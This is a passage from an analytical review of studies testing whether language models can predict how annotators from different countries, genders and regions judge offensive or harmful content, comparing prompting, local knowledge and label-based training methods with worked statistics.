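Two of their examples involve nationality. In one, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object to a post about a historically sensitive topic, although Japanese annotators generally call fewer posts offensive than other annotators do. This is what we would expect if the model knew the country's ranking.

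The other is a post that attacks Canadians. With a profile alone, the model predicted that a Canadian annotator wouldn't differ from the pool. With reasoning, it correctly predicted that the annotator would be more sensitive. But 43% of all annotators called the post offensive, so one Canadian's objection is weak evidence about Canadians in general. The researchers also warn that the model's reasoning relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that women are more sensitive to some kinds of offensive content.

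### One forecast or several human labels

Researchers can also ask a model to forecast a group's average directly. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would rate a comment as toxic.

On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people, all in the United States, rated each of 120 online comments. The share of each group who called a comment toxic counted as the correct answer for that group. A single forecast from a GPT model was about as accurate for women as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

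That result is useful, but the standard is lower than it may sound. On a comment that 60% of women find toxic, the average of three women's votes typically differs from that figure by about 28 percentage points, and the average of five by about 22. The errors are smaller on comments where more women agree.

Amin and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the squared error after averaging k answers:

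squared error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is the average error, V is the variance of one answer around its average, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different answers. Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so adding more answers can't correct an error they all share.

A randomly chosen woman's vote is an unbiased estimate of the share of women who find a comment toxic, but its variance is high. A model gives nearly the same forecast each time, so its variance is low and almost all of its error is bias. If it always guesses 15 points too high, its squared error is about 0.0225 however often it answers. On a comment that 60% of women find toxic, the average of k women's votes has an expected squared error of 0.24 / k, so it takes at least 11 women's votes to get a smaller error than the model's.

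The models also predicted the group's views better than individual people did, even people who belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many others would find a comment toxic. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend model forecasts mainly for large, varied groups and small annotation budgets.

If this carried over to nationality, a group forecast might be about as reliable as a CREHate country label, which comes from five votes. That would be far more encouraging than the results for nationality personas. But men and women in the United States agree about most comments, so a model could predict women's average rating well by predicting everyone's. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 on offensiveness ratings by age group, concludes that conditioning a model on a demographic label is no substitute for annotations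 from that group.

### Comparing forecasts for two groups

Amin and colleagues recognised that a model could make good forecasts for a group without capturing how that group differs from others, so they tested for this. For each comment, they subtracted one group's real average from another's and did the same with the forecasts. They calculated the correlation between the real and predicted differences. A model that gives both groups the same forecast always predicts a difference of zero, so it gets no credit for identifying which comments are generally toxic.

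| Groups compared | People guessing about their own group | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.265 | Up to 0.343 |
| Men and non-binary people | 0.312 | 0.053 to 0.075 for three models that did significantly worse |
| Women and non-binary people | 0.078 | No correlation distinguishable from zero |

On women and men, the best models did about as well as people. On men and non-binary people, most of the 19 models did worse, and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close to the human score. Amin and colleagues attribute this to training data containing few non-binary perspectives.

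The human advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The three significant differences have p-values between 0.020 and 0.030, so they would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 19 models. The real differences are also noisy, because each comment had only 15 non-binary raters.

Amin and colleagues say that women's and non-binary people's ratings were too similar to tell apart, and give the spread of the differences between them as about 0.032. With so few raters, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.1, so 0.032 may be a variance. If so, the two groups' averages differed more than the paper implies.

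The equivalent test for nationality would be to forecast how two countries will judge the same posts and compare the predicted differences with the real ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports a similar test on everyday behaviour instead of abusive posts. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro forecast how people in 90 societies would rate 150 scenarios, each a behaviour in a particular setting.

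The models' forecasts varied between societies 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the forecasts and the real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did better on kissing, flirting and other behaviour that people may find vulgar than on ordinary activities such as talking or reading a newspaper.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the country names helped. Let s be the spread of the forecasts between societies as a fraction of the real spread, and r the correlation. Once the average for all societies is removed from both, the squared error, compared with predicting no differences at all, is

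relative error = 1 + s² − 2rs

For Gemini, s is 0.47 and r is 0.33, so the relative error is 0.91, a 9% improvement. The improvement is about 2% for the two GPT models and zero for Claude. These figures are imprecise because they rely on averages over 150 scenarios, but the forecasts clearly contained little usable information about national differences.

The formula also shows that exaggerating the predicted differences between societies wouldn't help. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models made societies look too similar, but with correlations this low, widening the forecasts to match the real spread would raise the error to at least 1.34. The models would first have to learn which societies object to which behaviour.

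### Why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in the other

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning helped models use demographic information, while Amin and colleagues found that reasoning could make group forecasts worse. The two teams tested different kinds of reasoning.

Wang and colleagues gave the model a fixed sequence of short steps. The model had to summarise the post, identify any norm it might break, estimate how a broad pool would split, and then consider whether the annotator's group would differ. In the prompt, they told the model that "no difference" was often the right answer and that it should not infer an opinion from an identity. They turned off the models' built-in thinking modes, except in the largest Qwen model.

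Amin and colleagues turned on those thinking modes without constraining how the model reasoned. In samples of the reasoning about non-binary people, they found that models often stopped predicting what people would say and started judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. They call this "criterion drift".

One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B predicted that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic, reasoning that they weren't the target. The real figure was 89%. The model had focused on whom the comment attacked instead of how people would react to it. In Wang and colleagues' format, the step about the broad pool may prevent this error by keeping the model focused on how people vote.

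The lower estimates that came with reasoning helped or hurt accuracy depending on where the model started. On average, non-binary annotators called 63% of the comments toxic. Qwen3 8B predicted 79% without reasoning, so lower estimates brought it closer to the annotators' average. Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano already predicted 61% and 59% without reasoning, so lower estimates took them further away.

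Wang and colleagues' comparison prompts also suggest that free-form reasoning increases error. When they asked for it without providing a profile, GPT-4o-mini's squared error for groups rose from 0.265 to 0.312, and Haiku's rose from 0.189 to 0.232. With a profile, free-form reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's error.

Structured reasoning also helps less than Wang and colleagues suggest in their summary. It improved the predicted deviations, but its squared error for groups was slightly higher than that of a profile alone (0.235 against 0.230). For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rose from 0.221 to 0.342.

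Both commercial models had a lower group error with a simple request that included a profile and no reasoning than with the structured format (0.211 against 0.257 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.175 against 0.198 for Haiku). But Haiku's yes-or-no verdicts were much worse with the simple request, so its low squared error may partly reflect a tendency not to call anything offensive.

Even in Amin and colleagues' results, reasoning didn't always hurt. GPT-5.1 predicted differences between women and men best with moderate reasoning, scoring 0.343, and fell to 0.199 with high reasoning. No one seems to have tested either kind of reasoning on separate countries' offence labels.

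## Methods that add more than the country's name

Reasoning prompts are meant to help a model make better use of the information it already has about a country. Researchers have also tried rewording the question, translating it, and giving the model information that the country's name leaves out, such as the meanings of local symbols or the votes of local people. Methods that supply more local information also require more work from local people before they can be used.

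### Asking for a forecast

A prompt can be reworded at no cost. In their survey study, Wedgwood and colleagues compared two wordings on four models, a nationality persona ("Answer as if you are from" a country) and a group forecast. The table shows how far each wording shifted the models' answers and how much closer it moved them to real respondents' answers.

| Model | Persona: shift | Persona: closer by | Forecast: shift | Forecast: closer by |
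|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.261 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.238 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.216 | 0.020 | 0.255 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.209 | 0.019 |

Forecasts shifted every model's answers further than personas did, and for three of the four models a larger share of the shift was improvement. For GPT-5.4, that share was 28% with a forecast and 16% with a persona. The forecast beat the persona in all 13 combinations of country and language for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, in 11 for Qwen, and in 7 for Claude. Gemini gave usable answers to 79% of the questions when forecasting and 86% with a persona, so its two scores cover somewhat different questions.

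The study didn't score forecasts for one country against the answers of people in another, so less extreme answers could account for part of the gain, as with the demographic profiles in the previous section. Each model gave a single answer, and on questions with ordered options, the median is the single answer closest to a spread of human answers.

On religion, however, the country's name clearly had some effect. GPT-5.4's forecasts placed the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average for religiosity, and Britain, Canada and China well below it, as the real answers did. A general move towards the middle wouldn't produce that order.

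Wedgwood and colleagues did not test judgements of offensive posts, and two of their results suggest that the advantage could be small on CREHate. GPT-5.4's forecasts improved its answers by only 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States, perhaps because models handle large, familiar contrasts better than small differences between similar countries. The gains were also largest on questions about religion and science (0.187 for GPT-5.4), and knowing how religious a country is doesn't show which words its people consider slurs.

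On offence, the closest evidence is Sun and colleagues' forecasts by race, which had mixed results.

### Asking in the local language

Bui and colleagues also translated their English questions about the Multi³Hate memes into each meme's language for GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL. GPT-4o's accuracy on the matching country's labels rose by 0.3 points in German and 0.7 in Mandarin, and fell by 0.2 in Spanish. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 0.7 points in German and 0.8 in Spanish but rose by 5.1 in Hindi. None of the changes on the matching country's labels was statistically significant.

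Even if the 5.1-point gain is real and 300 memes were too few to confirm it, the Hindi prompts seem to have helped Qwen2-VL judge Hindi memes in general, without moving it towards Indian annotators in particular. With the same prompts, its accuracy rose by 5.3 points on Mexican labels, 6.1 on German labels and 6.5 on Chinese labels. Hindi prompts also significantly raised GPT-4o's accuracy on American, German and Mexican labels, by 1.5 to 2.9 points.

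Translating the meme had a larger effect than translating the question. When GPT-4o saw only the image and an English question, switching the captions from English to Hindi raised its accuracy on Indian labels from 63.1% to 65.4% and lowered its accuracy on American labels from 75.8% to 69.7%. The gap between the two countries shrank from 12.7 points to 4.3, mostly because GPT-4o became worse at matching the American labels.

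Changing only the language didn't help on surveys either. When Wedgwood and colleagues translated the questions without naming a country, three of the four models gave answers slightly further from those of people who speak the language, while Gemini's answers moved 0.012 closer.

Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models, each built for one main language: Jais-2-8B for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None forecast survey answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Jais's forecasts were 0.022 further from Arabic-speaking respondents' answers than the English baseline was, while GPT-5.4's were 0.114 closer. Jais and YandexGPT have only 8 billion parameters, so local training text may still help, even though it didn't make up for the models' other weaknesses here.

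### Supplying documented local knowledge

A prompt can also explain local symbols and expressions to the model, much as Meta's slur lists do for its moderators. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests to image generators. One request describes a tourist smiling at the camera while making a two-finger gesture with the back of his hand outward. The gesture seems harmless in most of the world but is an insult in parts of Europe.

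The researchers built a knowledge base for each of six world regions. Each entry described a symbol, gesture or practice and why it is harmful in that region. Entries needed at least two independent sources, such as the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols or Indian court cases about caste insults, and approval from two student researchers, at least one of them a native speaker. A language model then wrote everyday scenes that contained the symbols without explaining them. This produced 10,709 culture-specific requests, which the researchers compared with 2,648 controls that people anywhere would recognise as harmful.

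Qwen3.5-27B scored every request from 0 to 10 for a stated kind of harm, using seven prompts. Six gave it the persona of an anthropologist who specialised in one region, along with a general description of that region's history, taboos and coded references. The seventh, "culture-blind" prompt had no persona or regional description.

On the culture-specific requests, the persona for the matching region gave an average score of 7.74, while the culture-blind judge gave 6.92. On the controls, the two averages differed by only 0.02, so the personas weren't stricter about everything.

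Jang and colleagues also scored every request with the personas for the other five regions, which allows the same comparison as the matched-country gain, but with harm scores instead of accuracy. Requests scored 0.85 points higher with the matching persona than the average with the others. The difference was positive for all six regions, from 0.58 for South Asia to 1.35 for North America. Using the right regional prompt clearly mattered here, unlike using the right country name with GPT-4 on CREHate.

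Some of the regional descriptions name codes that also appear in the requests, such as "1488", a number used by neo-Nazis. The researchers therefore removed every request with a symbol or theme mentioned in the matching description, which was about a third of the requests. The matching persona still scored 0.75 points above the others.

But it's less clear how much of the effect came from the knowledge itself. The persona text also encourages the judge to look for hidden meanings. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues kept the East Asian persona and changed only the knowledge in its prompt:

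| Knowledge given to the East Asian persona | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| East Asian | 7.67 |
| None | 7.45 |
| European | 7.16 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the persona's advantage comes from the knowledge, not from the instruction to look for hidden meanings. The right knowledge did produce higher scores than the wrong knowledge, but only 0.22 points higher than no knowledge. In the main experiment, the East Asian persona scored 0.95 points above the culture-blind judge. If the two experiments are comparable, most of that difference would have appeared without the knowledge.

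The effect also depends on the wording and the model. Telling the judge not to inflate its scores suppressed the effect. When GPT-5.5 was the judge, the East Asian persona raised scores by 0.58 points on culture-specific requests but also by 0.25 points on controls, so some of the increase came from general strictness.

### What people validated

Twenty-six volunteers from 12 countries checked the culture-specific requests. For each request, at least one native speaker from the region confirmed that it was harmful there. This supports calling the requests harmful, but it doesn't provide a human score to compare with the judge's 7.74. One confirmation also can't show how many people in the region would take offence, and a region such as East Asia contains several countries.

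A larger problem for moderation is that every culture-specific request is harmful in its own region. The benchmark therefore can't measure false alarms on harmless local scenes, and a judge that flagged every gesture and number would score well. The researchers also removed symbols whose meanings are disputed or vary with context. This was a sensible way to make the benchmark reliable, but it excluded the symbols for which knowing a country's offence threshold would be most useful.

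Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, did compare model judges with local people, but on the behaviour of AI systems rather than hateful posts. Sixty annotators, five for each of 12 countries, read short texts and judged whether an AI showed a behaviour such as political bias, implicit stereotyping or encouraging a delusion, answering yes, partially or no. Four commercial models judged the same texts.

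Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority answer 67.7% of the time. Its weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.631, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.633. According to Ayad and colleagues, the models' answers varied less between countries than people's did.

That difference is hard to attribute to culture. Each country's annotators read texts that a model had adapted to their country, so two countries' answers could differ because the texts did. Annotators from the same country also agreed little with one another. Weighted kappa was 0.280 overall, ranging from 0.543 in Nigeria to 0.103 in France. At that level, another five French annotators could easily have produced different majority labels. The models agreed most with annotators in the countries where annotators agreed most with one another, which suggests that some of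 the models' apparent cultural blindness was noise in the labels.

Jang and colleagues tested the effect of local knowledge but had no human scores, while Ayad and colleagues had human labels but didn't test whether local knowledge would bring the models closer to those labels. A test for moderation would need to measure the effect of local knowledge against human labels, on a mixture of offensive and harmless local posts.

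### Showing the model someone's earlier labels

Labels contain information that a description of local culture may leave out, such as a particular person's cut-off. *Seeing Hate Differently* tested this in a small experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023. The model predicted individual annotators' votes in CREHate from one of four prompts. One contained only the post. The others added the annotator's background (nationality, age, education, ethnicity, gender, politics, religion and sexual orientation), five posts the annotator had already labelled, or both.

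| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 57.17% | 55.15 |
| Post and background | 56.79% | 47.80 |
| Post and five earlier labels | 61.47% | 57.83 |
| Post, background and five earlier labels | 60.31% | 57.26 |

Five labels raised accuracy by 4.3 points, while eight background traits slightly lowered it. Adding the traits to a prompt that already had the labels also lowered accuracy.

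The five labelled examples may have improved the model's accuracy by teaching it what "hateful" means in the dataset, rather than anything about the annotator. A control prompt with five labels from a different annotator would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The model's accuracy was also only 57% to begin with, so almost any example may have helped it.

The obvious adaptation for moderation would be to show the model posts with the labels that most raters in a country gave them. Even a few dozen examples could reveal that people there are stricter than the model. The examples would help less with ranking posts by offensiveness, because the label on one local slur gives the model little information about another.

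### Building a hate subspace

The main method in *Seeing Hate Differently* uses far more labels. It trains a classifier to predict how a person with a given combination of traits will vote. The result is a numerical profile that the paper calls the person's "hate subspace". The method has five steps:

1. List every combination of each annotator's traits. A Christian American man belongs to "Christian", "American", "man", "Christian American" and so on, seven combinations in all. Across CREHate's annotators there are more than 60,000.
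2. Pool the votes for each combination. If this man votes on a post, his vote counts towards all seven. Nobody knows which trait influenced him, but if many Christians with different nationalities vote alike, the pooled votes will show it.
3. Build a table with a row for each combination and a column for each post. The method fills it using TF-IDF, a formula from document search that gives more weight to whatever distinguishes one row from the others.
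4. Compress the table, so that each combination c and each post w has a short list of numbers, p and q, plus a single number for its general tendency, b.
5. Add up the numbers for all of a person's combinations, using weights that the classifier learns. The classifier then combines this profile with the post's text to predict the person's vote.

In the fourth step, the method estimates each entry in the table as

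estimate = μ + b_c + b_w + p · q

where μ is the overall average. The term b_c can represent a group that has high values on every post, which is roughly a difference in cut-off. The product p · q can be high for one post and low for another, so it can represent a difference in ranking. The Rasch model in the first section had no term like this.

The researchers trained the classifier on 70% of the posts and tested it on 15%. The table includes two versions of the classifier, each with one component removed.

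| Method | Accuracy on individual votes |
|---|---|
| Hate subspace | 77.37% |
| Hate subspace without the post's numbers, q | 76.84% |
| Hate subspace without the person's profile | 76.20% |
| BERT (an older language model) trained with the same traits | 76.38% |
| GPT-5, given the traits but no training | 71.08% |

In CREHate, GPT-5 matched individual votes about as often as two people from the same country would match each other, which the earlier estimates put at 67% to 73%. Training added about six points, mostly from learning how CREHate's annotators vote in general. The annotator's profile added only 1.2 points, and it combines eight traits, so nationality alone could have added even less.

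The paper also doesn't explain how the method obtains q for a test post. q comes from people's votes, and votes on test posts should not be available to the method. If they did influence q, they could have inflated the result. This may not matter much, because the version without q still did slightly better than BERT.

The researchers aren't sure that the method captures culture. They gave the classifier the sentence "These disgusting [object]" with either "female" or "male" filled in. If it had learned that people are more sensitive to attacks on their own group, its average scores for women should have been higher than those for men on the attack on women and lower on the attack on men. Instead, they were higher on both, at 0.614 against 0.579 for the attack on women and 0.626 against 0.603 for the attack on men. This looks mostly like a difference in the cut-off for offensiveness. Women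 may be stricter in general, so the result doesn't rule out cultural knowledge, but it isn't evidence for it.

### Training on country labels

A classifier can also learn a country's majority labels directly. In the first version of *CREHate*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) trained single models to predict all five countries' labels. They tried multi-labelling, in which a model produces the five labels together, and multi-task learning, in which the countries share most of a model but learn their labels as separate tasks. They also tried culture tagging, which adds a marker with the country's name to each post. These models were up to 8.2% more accurate than separate classifiers each trained on one country's labels.

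The figure is for the best case, and the comparison favours the shared models for a reason unrelated to culture. A classifier trained only on Singapore's labels learns from five noisy votes per post, while a shared model learns from 25. Countries agree on most posts, so the other 20 votes mainly help the shared model learn what all the countries consider hateful. A model trained on all 25 votes without country information might have improved nearly as much.

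Bui and colleagues' training test, described earlier, isolates the effect of nationality better, and it showed an advantage of only 1.8 points. That is larger than GPT-4's average gain of 0.2 points from matching the country on CREHate, although the datasets and models differ.

How much a label reveals about a country also depends on the kind of post. On the 980 older, mostly North American posts in CREHate, only two of the ten pairs of countries differed significantly in how often their annotators chose the label "hate". At least eight pairs differed on the 150 Australian posts, as did at least eight on the British posts and on the South African posts. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a platform with a limited budget should collect labels on local posts.

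### How many local votes each method needs

The main appeal of prompting with only a country's name is that it needs no labels. The table compares the alternatives, where a vote is one annotator's judgment of one post.

| Method | Local votes needed | Result for hate or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Group forecast | None | No published test by country found |
| Prompt in the local language | None, but someone must translate it | No significant change on the matching country's labels |
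| Documented local knowledge | None, but local people must help compile and check it | Higher harm scores for local symbols, with no human scores for comparison |
| Earlier labels in the prompt | 5 per person | 4.3 points more accurate on individual votes, with a weak model |
| Hate subspace | About 27,700 across five countries | 1.2 points more accurate on individual votes than without the person's profile |
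| Training on country labels | About 1,000 per country for Multi³Hate, and up to 7,900 for CREHate | 1.8 points better than training on another country's labels (Multi³Hate) |

Adding documented knowledge is the only method here that can explain an unfamiliar symbol without a labelled example of it. The knowledge has to be updated when meanings change, as the meaning of "tugeges" did in Kenya.

The zeros in the table are slightly misleading, because a platform can't know whether a prompt works in a country without asking people there. It can keep the cost down by collecting votes only on posts where two prompts give different verdicts, since the other posts can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a platform runs 2,000 posts through a prompt that names the right country and another that names a wrong one, and the verdicts differ on 200. If the right country's prompt is correct on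 120 of these and the wrong country's on 80, the gain is

(120 − 80) / 2,000 = 2 percentage points

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With five local annotators per post, the test would take 1,000 votes instead of the 10,000 needed to label every post. Bui and colleagues used about as many to train a model on one country's labels, so checking a prompt properly can take as many labels as training a small classifier.
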